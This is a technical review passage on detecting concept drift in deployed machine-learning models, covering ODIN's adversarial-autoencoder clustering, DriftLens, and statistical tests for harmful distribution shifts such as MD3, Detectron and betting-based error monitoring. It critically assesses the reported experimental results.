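Zhang and colleagues tested ICD3 on seven artificial and seven real datasets, with the largest cluster 15 times the size of the smallest. Each test had 250 unchanged batches and 250 with drift, so a detector that always gave the same answer would be 50% accurate. Two versions of ICD3 averaged about 73%. The best competing method averaged 55%, and OCDD scored 50% on every dataset because it never signaled drift. OCDD normally signals drift only when outliers make up more than 30% of its window, and a cluster with 6% of the data is too small to reach that threshold.

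Accuracy varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. With its standard classifier, ICD3 was 61% to 93% accurate on the artificial data. On four of the seven real datasets, neither version exceeded 55%, which is close to guessing. On the other three, the better version scored at least 94%. The drift was artificial even in the real datasets, where the researchers created it by reordering features and adding items from other classes.

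They also tested simpler versions of the method. With k-means clusters, training a separate classifier for each cluster gave better results than using one classifier for all the data on 10 of the 14 datasets, which gives some support for monitoring clusters separately.

Monitoring clusters separately can cause false alarms in small clusters, because they provide few items per batch. If one of two clusters is 15 times larger than the other, a batch of 500 contains about 31 items from the small one, and seven outliers among them are enough for an alarm. If the boundary normally excludes 10% of the small cluster's items, chance alone would produce an alarm in about 3% of batches.

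ICD3 can also miss a small, entirely new group. Suppose a batch of 500 items includes 31 from such a group, and their nearest prototype belongs to the large cluster. They make up only about 6% of the items assigned to that cluster, well below the 20% limit. DBSCAN could detect them as a new cluster if they were close enough together.

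## ODIN, a system that joins an adversarial encoder to density clusters

ODIN applies density-based clustering to video. Distances between raw images are of little use, so ODIN first compresses each image with an encoder, which Suprem and colleagues trained as part of a GAN with two discriminators. ODIN then groups the compressed images into clusters and signals drift when a new cluster forms. A second component then trains an object-detection network for the new cluster, and a third chooses which networks to run on each image. ODIN monitors only P(X) and assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same.

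Suppose ODIN has clusters for clear days and for nights, and the car then encounters snow for the first time. The encoder reduces a picture of a snowy street to 1,024 numbers, called its code. For the alarm to work well, this code should lie away from the codes of familiar scenes and close to those of other snowy streets.

### Holes in the latent space

An ordinary autoencoder guarantees neither. It is trained only to reconstruct images accurately, so the encoder can place codes anywhere as long as the decoder can rebuild the images. The codes tend to form scattered patches with empty regions, or holes, between them. No training image has a code in a hole, so the decoder isn't trained to produce images from codes there. Suprem and colleagues warn that an image from a new distribution can land in a hole, and that the decoder then returns an empty or meaningless picture. In a small demonstration,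 they trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 0 to 2, and it could not rebuild the digits 3 to 9.

A hole is not necessarily bad for a drift alarm, since a code in a normally empty region is easy to recognise as new. The more serious problem is that an ordinary autoencoder can "fracture" the data, giving very different codes to images that look alike (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015, *Adversarial Autoencoders*). If images of two nearly identical snowy streets get distant codes, snow may never form a cluster.

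Their remedy, the adversarial autoencoder, forces the codes into a chosen distribution, usually a standard normal distribution, in which every number varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A discriminator receives codes from the encoder and random vectors from the chosen distribution, and learns to tell them apart. The encoder acts as the generator and learns to produce codes that the discriminator classifies as random vectors. Training alternates between this adversarial training and ordinary reconstruction, because the encoder could otherwise match the chosen distribution with codes that contain no information about the image.

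Makhzani and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with codes of two numbers. The codes filled the target distribution without gaps, while a variational autoencoder, which pulls codes towards the target with a Kullback-Leibler penalty instead of a discriminator, left several regions empty. Their tests of how well the model captured the data used codes of only 8 and 15 numbers, so they do not establish that the match is as good with 1,024.

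### The second discriminator and the three losses

An adversarial autoencoder tends to rebuild blurry images, which suggests that its codes have lost some detail. Suprem and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, which compares real images with images that the decoder makes from random vectors. They call the whole network a dual-adversarial GAN, or DA-GAN. Write x for an image, E for the encoder, G for the decoder and r for a random vector from the standard normal distribution. D_Z is the discriminator for codes and D_I the one for images. The three losses are

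- latent loss: L_Z = log D_Z(r) + log(1 − D_Z(E(x)))
- image loss: L_I = log D_I(x) + log(1 − D_I(G(r)))
- reconstruction loss: L_R, the pixel-by-pixel difference between x and G(E(x))

and the total is

L = L_Z + L_I + 0.5 L_R

L_Z and L_I have the same form as the GAN objective, so training adjusts each discriminator to raise its term and the encoder or decoder to lower it. Suprem and colleagues give both terms a weight of 1 because they expect unequal weights to make training unstable. They give the reconstruction loss a weight of only 0.5 because it causes the holes.

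Training reduces the total loss in several steps. Each round updates the image discriminator, the decoder, the latent discriminator and the encoder in turn, and then updates the encoder and decoder together to lower the reconstruction error. The image discriminator can affect the encoder only indirectly, by changing the decoder, because it evaluates images made from random vectors that never pass through the encoder. The ODIN paper nevertheless claims that this discriminator forces the encoder to record more information. The published pseudocode uses the same symbol for the decoded random vector and the reconstruction, so code that follows it literally will compare each image with an unrelated artificial one.

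After training, ODIN keeps only the encoder, so it doesn't rely on how either discriminator responds to images unlike its training data. But the encoder has a similar weakness. If it never trained on snow, none of the three losses determines where it will place a snowy street.

### Density bands and the assignment rule

ODIN describes each cluster by its centre, the average of its codes, and by a density band, the range of distances from the centre that holds a set share of the cluster's points. It rescales distances to run from 0 to 1. If f(s) is the density of points at distance s, the band runs from Δ_l to Δ_h, where

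∫ f(s) ds from Δ_l to Δ_h = Δ

and Δ is the chosen share. The band starts at the most common distance and widens in both directions until it holds that share. Suprem and colleagues describe a share of 0.5 but used 0.75 in their detection tests.

ODIN measures the distance from the snowy street image's code to the centre of every cluster. If the distance to a cluster falls inside that cluster's band, the image joins the cluster, and ODIN updates the band and the cluster's object-detection network. If the image falls outside every band, it joins a temporary cluster.

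With a share of 0.75, a quarter of a cluster's own images lie outside its band. Some of these fall inside the bands of other clusters. In the dashboard-camera data, 8% of images fell outside every band, and 39% fell inside more than one.

The update rule, if implemented literally, is flawed because it narrows a cluster's band as the cluster grows. A cluster accepts only images that fall inside its band, so more than 75% of its points end up inside, and the recomputed band has to be narrower. By the time a cluster has grown eightfold, its band would be half as wide or less. Computing the bands from a fixed reference sample would avoid this and would also stop them from following data that move slowly.

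### The temporary cluster and the alarm

ODIN does not signal drift after a single image of a snowy street. It adds the image to the temporary cluster and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of distances inside that cluster's band before and after the addition. A divergence near 0 means that enough images have arrived to describe the new group. Once the divergence approaches 0 and the edges of the band stop moving, ODIN makes the temporary cluster permanent, signals drift and starts a new, empty temporary cluster. Suprem's earlier scheme for social media posts used the opposite rule, signaling drift when the divergence between old and new data was large.

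ODIN therefore takes longer to detect gradual drift. If the temporary cluster needs 500 snowy images to stabilize and 10% of the images in the stream show snow, ODIN raises the alarm after about 5,000 images.

The rule does not check whether the new images resemble one another. As any cluster grows, each new image changes it less, whatever the images contain. Suppose the images in the temporary cluster are spread evenly over ten ranges of distance, and one more image falls in one of those ranges. The divergence is about 0.026 if the cluster held 10 images before, 0.0004 if 100, and 0.000004 if 1,000. A cluster of a thousand unrelated images, such as ones with sun glare or smears on the lens, would stabilize just as a cluster of a thousand snowy streets would. The test works much like a count of images outside the bands, whereas DBSCAN would leave scattered images as noise.

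Ordinary images could set off the same alarm. ODIN processes about 140 images a second, so if 8% of them fall outside every band, the temporary cluster gains 1,000 images in about 90 seconds. Only four clusters formed in the main experiment, so something must have prevented these false alarms, but the ODIN paper does not say how small the divergence has to be. ODIN also has only one temporary cluster at a time, so two new conditions that begin together, such as snow and fog, would share it.

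### Why a band can suit better than a ball

A band suits a cluster in high dimensions because almost no points lie near the centre. A ball, which contains every point within some distance of the centre, is more natural in two or three dimensions. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains that the squared length of a standard normal vector of d numbers follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With 1,024 numbers, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length is close to √1,024 = 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. About 95% of vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4. The density is still highest at the centre, as *SCOPED* (2025) notes, but the thin shell has so much more volume that it contains nearly all the points.

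A band can detect a change that a ball would miss. If fog shrinks every number in a code by 10%, the typical length falls from 32 to 28.8. A band that holds 75% of the normal codes runs from about 31.2 to 32.8, so it excludes almost all the foggy images. A ball that holds the same share has a radius of about 32.5, so it includes almost all of them. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes an outlier score based on the same idea, |‖z‖ − √d|, where ‖z‖ is the length of the code.

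Distance does not measure direction, though. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that a vector can have the right length without being a typical sample. Suppose snow raises one of the 1,024 numbers by 5 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on that number would separate snowy images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the average squared length would rise only from 1,024 to 1,049, for a typical length of 32.4. About 68% of the snowy images would fall inside the old band, compared with 75% of the ordinary ones, and ODIN would add those snowy images to the old cluster.

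ODIN's real clusters are probably much less like a thin shell than this calculation implies. In the paper's histogram of one cluster, only the region within about 0.18 of the centre is empty. If the farthest point is at 1, that region covers 18% of the radius. A few thousand vectors from a 1,024-dimensional standard normal distribution would leave more than 80% of the radius empty, while about ten independent dimensions would leave something closer to 18%. The codes in that cluster therefore vary in far fewer than 1,024 independent ways, so a band has less advantage over a ball.

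### One normal distribution and several clusters

Suprem and colleagues say the latent discriminator makes the encoder separate classes more clearly, but the loss gives little reason to expect this. The discriminator receives no information about classes, and it rewards the encoder for producing codes that fill a single cloud.

A standard normal distribution has one peak and no gaps, and so does its projection onto any line. If the encoder's codes matched it perfectly, clear days and nights would occupy neighbouring parts of one cloud, with no gap between them for a density-based method to find. The match is never perfect, which leaves some room for clusters. The loss constrains only the codes of training images, so the codes of a new kind of scene can fall outside the cloud. ODIN can also divide a continuous cloud by distance from several centres, but the divisions will overlap, as they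 did for 39% of the dashboard-camera images.

Other target distributions allow for separate groups. Makhzani and colleagues fitted the codes to a mixture of ten two-dimensional normal distributions and used some labelled images to assign one distribution to each digit. They also gave the encoder a separate output that sorts images into a fixed number of clusters without using labels. When each cluster took the label of its most typical image, the error rate on test digits was 9.55% with 16 clusters and 4.10% with 30. *Learning Priors for Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) describes a network that learns to reshape the hand-picked distribution to suit the data. Suprem and colleagues did not compare ODIN with any of these. A mixture needs the number of groups fixed in advance, which is awkward when the purpose is to find unexpected groups.

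### Tests with hidden classes

To test the encoder, Suprem and colleagues hid some classes during training and then used them as outliers. The datasets were MNIST, with two digits hidden, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The methods they compared included Local Outlier Factor (LOF), DRAE, which uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and versions of ODIN's detector with an ordinary or an adversarial autoencoder. The table gives F1 scores.

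| Data | Share of outliers | LOF | DRAE | Ordinary autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | DA-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 50% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | – | – | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | – | – | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

DA-GAN also scored 0.99 with no outliers, so F1 must measure how well a method recognises the normal images. Accepting every image as normal would then score 0.95 with 10% outliers and 0.67 with 50%. LOF scored lower in both cases, so it was a weak baseline. The comparison between encoders is more informative. With 50% outliers, the latent discriminator added 8 points on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, and the image discriminator added another 4 or 5.

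These results support the encoder but do not test the alarm. The images had no order in time, so the experiment could not measure detection delay or the number of false alarms on a stream. The experiment also used unseen classes, as Kong and Ramanan's tests of discriminators did, and an unseen class is a larger change than much real drift.

### The Berkeley DeepDrive clusters

The dashboard-camera images come from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection in which most images are labelled by weather and time of day. Suprem and colleagues trained the encoder on about 20,000 images that lacked these labels, then gradually introduced the labelled subsets. ODIN formed four clusters without using the labels. One received 99% of the clear daytime images, another nearly all the night images in any weather, a third 80% of the rainy daytime images, and the fourth 99% of the snowy daytime images. These groups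 are sensible and differ in ways that matter for object detection.

ODIN assigned 35% of the unlabelled images to the night cluster, so the encoder had probably encountered night images before the test. It assigned almost none to the snow cluster, so snow is the better test of a new condition. The study does not report a false alarm rate or a measured delay for any of the four clusters, and it did not run another detector on the same images.

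### What the headline figures measure

Suprem and colleagues report that ODIN doubles accuracy and processes six times as many images per second as a static system. The static system runs one large object-detection network, YOLOv3, on every image. ODIN runs smaller networks, each trained on one cluster, and chooses among them. The comparison therefore changes the size of the network and its training data as well as adding drift detection. A test in which the systems counted cars helps to separate these effects:

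| System | Networks | Accuracy of car counts | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | one large, general | 0.65 | 24 |
| ODIN-Heavy | large, specialised | 0.97 | 20 |
| ODIN | small, specialised | 0.94 | 140 |

All the extra speed comes from the smaller networks, because the large specialised networks were slightly slower than the static system. An operator could get this speed without a drift detector by deploying one small network. The sixfold reduction in memory that the paper claims is also based on comparing one small network with one large one. ODIN's four small networks together take 148 megabytes, compared with 237 for the large one, a 1.6-fold reduction.

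ODIN's accuracy comes from specialised training and from choosing the right network. In the component study, mean average precision was 0.24 for the static system and 0.40 for ODIN. When ODIN always used its newest network instead of choosing by cluster, it scored 0.25, losing nearly all the gain. The detector contributes because the choice depends on the clusters. However, the study did not test alternatives to the detector, and sorting the images by their weather labels or with k-means might have worked as well. ODIN also assumes that correct labels are available for each new cluster. Until they arrive, it uses a small network trained on the large network's outputs, which is usually no more accurate than the large one.

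Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The small network trained on the rain cluster beat the large general network on all five test sets, including night images, where it scored 0.269 against 0.188. A better match between training and test conditions cannot explain the night result. The study also does not describe a separate test set for the specialised networks, so the tests may include images those networks trained on, whereas the general network trained on a separate part of the collection.

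ODIN did not double accuracy in every test either. When it used its density bands to choose networks, it scored between 0.36 and 0.43 on each of the clear-day, night, rain and snow sets, but only 0.249 on the whole collection, against 0.240 for the static system. Weighting the networks by distance from the cluster centres did better on the whole collection, at 0.281. The paper does not explain the large gap between the scores on the whole collection and on its parts, though some gap is possible because average precision on a mixture is not simply the average over its parts.

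### DriftLens and other detectors that reuse features

A deployed image classifier already turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features or embeddings, before it chooses a label. A detector can monitor these features without training a separate encoder. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, do this in DriftLens:

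1. DriftLens runs the training data through the deployed classifier and collects the features.
2. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, reduces each list of features to 150 numbers in most of the tests.
3. DriftLens records the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reduced features.
4. It does the same for each new window and computes the distance between the two summaries.
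5. To set the threshold, it computes this distance for 10,000 random windows of data without drift, discards the largest 1%, and takes the largest that remains.

The measure is the Fréchet distance between two normal distributions:

‖μ_old − μ_new‖² + Tr( Σ_old + Σ_new − 2√(Σ_old Σ_new) )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the mean has moved, and the second measures changes in spread and correlation. In the earlier example, where snow raises one number by 5, a window full of snowy images adds 25 to the first term. DriftLens would detect this easily if the reduction to 150 numbers kept that direction, whereas ODIN's band would miss most of it. DriftLens also computes a separate distance for each predicted label, so an operator can see which labels the drift affects most.

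Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens in 17 settings with text, images and speech. They created drift by adding hidden classes, blurring images, or adding groups missing from the training data, such as male nurses in a set of biographies. Most tests changed 5% to 20% of each window. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on unchanged windows and on drifted ones, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0. DriftLens did best in 15 of the 17. On the larger datasets it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best of four statistical tests, which included maximum mean discrepancy and Kolmogorov-Smirnov. It never took more than 0.2 seconds per window once the features were available.

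The comparison probably favours DriftLens somewhat. Its threshold came from held-out data, while the other tests kept a default significance level of 0.05 and compared new windows with training data. A classifier's features often differ between training and unseen items even without drift, and a sensitive test will flag that difference as drift. Setting every detector's threshold on the same held-out windows would be fairer. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that a mean and a covariance matrix cannot capture every change in a distribution, and that their windows had nearly equal numbers of each label.

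DriftLens uses clustering only to explain an alarm. It runs k-means on the features and displays the images nearest to each cluster's centre. In one test, the classifier had been trained without pictures of the sea and labelled many of them "glacier". One of the clusters for that label consisted of sea pictures, which would show an operator what had changed.

*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) trains a separate encoder with contrastive learning, which brings the codes of related samples together and pushes those of unrelated samples apart. It then compares the codes of consecutive time periods. Neither this method nor DriftLens trains a GAN. Greco and colleagues object that autoencoder-based detectors need an extra model and mainly suit images. Drift researchers were still using GANs in 2024, in DriftGAN and GLDD, but detectors can now start from good features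 without one.

### Video systems in 2026

Two video systems from 2026 also work without a GAN, and neither waits for a new cluster to form. In *Remembrall*, Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026) retrain a small network on the camera device every 30 seconds by default. They argue that a short-lived scene may end before a delayed update takes effect, and they treat drift detection as a separate option that an operator could add.

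Remembrall keeps only two networks, whereas ODIN keeps one for each cluster. Its base network stores what past scenes have in common, and a specialised copy adapts to the current scene using labels from a larger network. This works because scenes that look different often have similar features. The median cosine similarity between scenes was 0.65, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. Remembrall still measures how far the features have moved, but uses this to decide when to stop a round of training.

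In tests on more than 50 hours of drone and dashboard-camera video, Remembrall's median accuracy was 18% to 45% higher than that of two earlier systems. One, RECL, keeps a collection of past networks and reuses the closest match, much as ODIN does. On a small drone processor, maintaining that collection took 71% of the computing time. Ramanujam and colleagues measured accuracy against labels produced by a large network, so the figures do not count mistakes that the large network also makes.

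Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DIALER* that a good pretrained model may not need retraining. They left DINOv3-S, a compact vision model pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, unchanged during deployment. It classified 88.8% of objects correctly on average across four driving datasets, including Berkeley DeepDrive. Under the same limit on computing power, it did up to 16% better than four systems that retrain, and it used far less computing power.

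Serious errors on rare objects are not visible in the average. The unchanged model labelled 41% of trucks and 24% of buses as cars. DIALER uses spare computing time to recheck uncertain predictions for common classes, which raised accuracy on rare classes by up to 14% and lowered it on common classes by less than 1%. Ryu and colleagues prepared their models on the first half of each stream and tested them on the second half, so few test conditions may have been as new to the models as the first snow was to ODIN.

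## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

ODIN and DriftLens detect changes in the inputs, but an operator mainly needs to know whether the model has become less accurate. A harmful shift raises the deployed model's error by more than a stated tolerance, such as 2 percentage points. Many input shifts don't raise error that much, and some of the largest increases occur without any input shift.

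### The blind spot of input monitoring

A hypothetical model reads 1,000 scans a month and labels a scan as diseased only if it shows a large shadow. The table shows the number of scans of each kind, and how many the model gets wrong, for each of three months. One month is normal. In another, the hospital has revised its protocol so that most small shadows count as disease. In the third, the old protocol still applies, but a screening programme has brought in more healthy people.

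| Scan | Model's label | Normal month: scans (errors) | New protocol: scans (errors) | Screening: scans (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | healthy | 300 (6) | 300 (6) | 600 (12) |
| Small shadow | healthy | 500 (30) | 500 (450) | 200 (12) |
| Large shadow | diseased | 200 (14) | 200 (14) | 200 (14) |
| Accuracy | | 95% | 53% | 96% |

The new protocol reduces accuracy from 95% to 53%, but the scans are the same as before. A detector that uses only the inputs is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as in a normal month. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it detects the drop in accuracy 5% of the time, and more scans will not increase that rate.

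The screening programme doubles the share of scans without a shadow, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for shadow size is 0.3, far above the threshold of 0.06 for two windows of 1,000 scans. Almost any input monitor would signal drift, but the alarm would be needless because the model has become slightly more accurate.

The same limit applies to every quantity a detector computes from the inputs, including a discriminator's score, the distance to a cluster's centre and the deployed model's own confidence. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of each of these quantities. Without labels or an assumption about P(Y|X), no GAN, clustering system or other input detector is guaranteed to find harm. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues note in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that detectors without labels usually rely on P(X) and P(Y|X) changing together.

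Even if P(Y|X) is fixed, the old data may not show whether a shift is harmful. For example, when a hospital for adults starts to admit children, the old data contain no information about the relation between scan and disease in children. Predicting whether the model will fail on children requires a further assumption.

The size of an input shift also doesn't indicate how much harm it does. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two classes of points on a plane. Each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The table shows how this shift affects the best classifier for the old data when the clouds' centers are 4 apart, as in the paper, and when they are 2 apart.

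| Distance between the classes | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 14% | 22% |

The larger input shift adds about 1 percentage point to the error, and the smaller one adds about 8 points. An operator who investigated the larger shift first would start with the less harmful one.

### Margin density

MD3, the method proposed in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, uses the deployed classifier to assess which input shifts are harmful. The same shift can make one classifier fail completely without harming another that relies on different features.

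MD3 monitors the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's margin, the region near the decision boundary where its predictions are least certain. A support vector machine has an explicit margin, a strip on either side of the boundary. For models without one, such as decision trees, MD3 trains an ensemble on different subsets of the features and counts the inputs for which the ensemble's prediction is uncertain.

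Suppose 8% of ordinary inputs fall in the margin. In a window of 1,000 inputs, that share has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so 12% is well outside the normal range. MD3 treats such a change as a reason to check the model. It needs labels to train the classifier and confirm the drift, but not for routine monitoring.

This assumes that harmful drift changes how many inputs lie near the boundary. The assumption is plausible for inputs that move gradually across the boundary, because they must pass through the margin. An abrupt shift can move inputs straight to the wrong side, where the classifier mislabels them with high confidence. Margin density also stays the same under the hospital's new protocol, because the scans and the classifier have not changed. The paper describes MD3 as tracking changes in P(Y|X) without labels, but it can do so only when the inputs change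 too.

The paper reports that, on six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, MD3 raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features, and performed comparably to a detector with every label. This is good evidence that using the classifier helps filter out irrelevant shifts, but MD3 could still miss the kinds of drift described above.

### Checking a model's error continuously

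Podkopaev and Ramdas's test measures harm directly. It needs true labels for some of the deployed model's inputs, though these may arrive late. It makes no assumption about the kind of drift, so it can detect the effect of the new protocol.

A standard test of the error rate limits false alarms only for a single check, so false alarms accumulate when the check is repeated, as they do when an operator tests the inputs every day.

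The Bonferroni correction can cover an unlimited number of checks if each successive check gets a smaller share of the permitted false alarm rate δ. The i-th check can use a level of

6δ / (π²i²)

and these levels add up to δ however many checks follow. With δ at 0.05, the first check has a level of 0.03, and the hundredth has a level of 0.000003. This is wasteful because successive checks share most of their data, so their mistakes tend to coincide.

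A more efficient approach treats the test as a series of bets. To test whether the error rate is at most 10%, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 each time the model makes an error and by 17/18 each time it is right. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is

0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 17/18 = 1

The stake therefore does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator can check the stake after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life.

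Running such bets against every possible error rate gives a lower bound, the smallest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. Podkopaev and Ramdas use time-uniform bounds of this kind in a simple procedure:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and a tolerance.
2. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound on the model's normal average loss.
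3. After each new label or batch of labels, update the lower bound on the average loss since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The betting bound requires a constant error rate after deployment, so a drifting error rate requires a different time-uniform bound, which applies to the running average of the loss.

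One experiment tested whether various distortions raised the error rate of a small network, trained on clean handwritten digits, by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a human it looks like the mildest distortion. Another experiment added three levels of fog to photographs given to a model that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced the share of sets containing the true label by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points. An input monitor could easily signal drift for the harmless distortions too.

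The running average makes the test slow after a long stable period. If the first 1,000 labels had an error rate of 10% and the rate then rises to 15%, the average does not pass 12% until another 667 labels have arrived. A monitor can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every label and raising an alarm when any of the tests signals a harmful shift. However, this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The average number of labels before a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ, which is 20 for δ at 0.05. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, δ has to be 0.0001.

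*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats detecting harmful drift as detecting when the average loss changed. The expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in the loss, which are the more harmful shifts.

### Detectron, a test based on disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced Detectron, which uses no labels from deployment, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They assume that P(Y|X) is fixed and test whether the training data determine the correct answers for the new inputs. If equally good classifiers can give very different answers for those inputs, there is little reason to trust the deployed one.

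Detectron works as follows:

1. It trains a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. The new classifier has to label the training data correctly but disagree with the deployed classifier on the new inputs.
2. It gives disagreement a very low weight. With 20 new inputs, each has a weight of 1/21, so disagreeing on all 20 is worth less than getting one more training item right.
3. It removes the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five times.
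4. It records the share of new inputs on which any of these classifiers disagreed with the deployed one.
5. It compares this share with the results of 100 runs of the same procedure on unseen data from before deployment, and raises an alarm if the share is higher than in 95% of them.

Another version uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare how uncertain the group of classifiers is about old and new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend it for its greater statistical power. They tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, on tissue images from several hospitals, and on international heart disease records. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at a false alarm rate of 5%. The ensemble combines several ordinary networks and also uses their uncertainty.

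| Data | New inputs | Detectron | Ensemble | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 33% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 68% | 4% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 14% | 11% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 100% | 82% | 59% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 64% | 98% |

Detectron can detect some shifts from very few inputs. But all three shifts in the experiment substantially reduced accuracy, and the researchers set the false alarm rate on data with no shift. The experiment therefore does not show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts, and ignoring them is the main advantage of a test for harm.

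When two classifiers agree on the training data but disagree on new inputs, the training data allow more than one answer, and the deployed model's answer may still be right. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a region that the training data did not cover. The classifier is still right every time, but another classifier can match it on the training data and disagree in the new region, so Detectron raises a false alarm.

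They also tested Detectron on a health survey dataset. With 2,000 inputs, it detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected only 40% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms. Part of this comparison looks unreliable, because Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with 100 inputs before any shift had begun. A test correctly calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate would have raised about 85, so the calibration must have failed somehow.

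Detectron also takes a lot of computation. A single check can involve training five models, and the 100 calibration runs can involve 500. Ginsberg and colleagues note that each model needs only a little training if it starts from the deployed model. They also warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the deployed model's class is too simple. For example, if only straight-line boundaries are allowed, the new models may have few ways to disagree with the deployed model even where it is wrong.

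A later method, D3M, also uses disagreement between models. It is designed to limit alarms from shifts that do not reduce performance, and *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports low false positive rates under such shifts.

### A label-free test with an error estimator

Amoukou and colleagues adapted the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas to work without labels from deployment. They replace the true errors with the output of an error estimator, a second model trained on labelled data to predict which inputs the deployed model gets wrong. The estimator only has to give higher scores to most of the inputs with large errors, so it doesn't need to predict the size of each error accurately.

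The method has a calibration stage and a monitoring stage:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled data that the deployed model did not train on.
2. On further labelled data, choose a cut-off for a high true error and another for a high estimated error. The method searches for the pair that finds the most true high errors while keeping false discoveries below 20% of the flagged inputs.
3. During deployment, record the share of inputs whose estimated error is above the cut-off.
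4. Subtract the share of false discoveries found in calibration, along with an allowance for chance that remains valid under continuous checking.
5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the normal share of high errors plus a tolerance.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration inputs have high errors. The estimator flags 180 inputs, and 144 of them have high errors. The other 36 are false discoveries, or 3.6% of the calibration inputs. If the estimator flags 30% of inputs after deployment, at least 26.4% (30% minus 3.6%) should have high errors, compared with 20% during calibration. Ignoring the allowance for chance, the method would raise an alarm.

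This calculation assumes that false discoveries do not become more common after deployment. If that holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The method is not guaranteed to detect harm, however.

Amoukou and colleagues also propose a more sensitive version, which they use in their main experiments. It compares the 26.4% with the 14.4% of calibration inputs that the estimator correctly flagged. The false discoveries cancel out, so this version in effect tests whether the estimator flags more inputs than before. Much like MD3, it monitors the inputs and concentrates on difficult ones.

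Tests on four tabular datasets used shifts created by removing groups from the training data and gradually introducing them after deployment. The sensitive version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

The gap in false alarms may partly reflect how harm was defined. Each method seems to have been judged against a version of itself that had the true labels. By that standard, 41% of the shifts were harmful for the sensitive version and 17% for the simpler method. When fewer shifts are harmful, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false, even if the detector is equally good.

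A test with natural shifts was harder. It used models trained on 2014 census data from individual American states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model then made predictions for the other states and for later years. The simpler method detected 1% of harmful shifts. The sensitive version detected 48%, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could therefore rely fairly well on its alarms but could conclude little when it raised none.

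### When the error estimator also fails

The error estimator receives the same unfamiliar inputs as the deployed model, so a drift that makes the model wrong can also make the estimator wrong, and without labels nobody can tell whether it has. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that label-free methods usually need many inputs to detect harm reliably and rely on assumptions that are difficult to validate.

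Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption held in only about half of the cases in their experiments. They argue that the violations were small, often raising the share of false discoveries by less than 0.01. A large rise would require a drift that specifically favoured inputs with high estimated error but low true error. They add that the method works even with poor estimators, since theirs typically explained less than 30% of the variation in errors.

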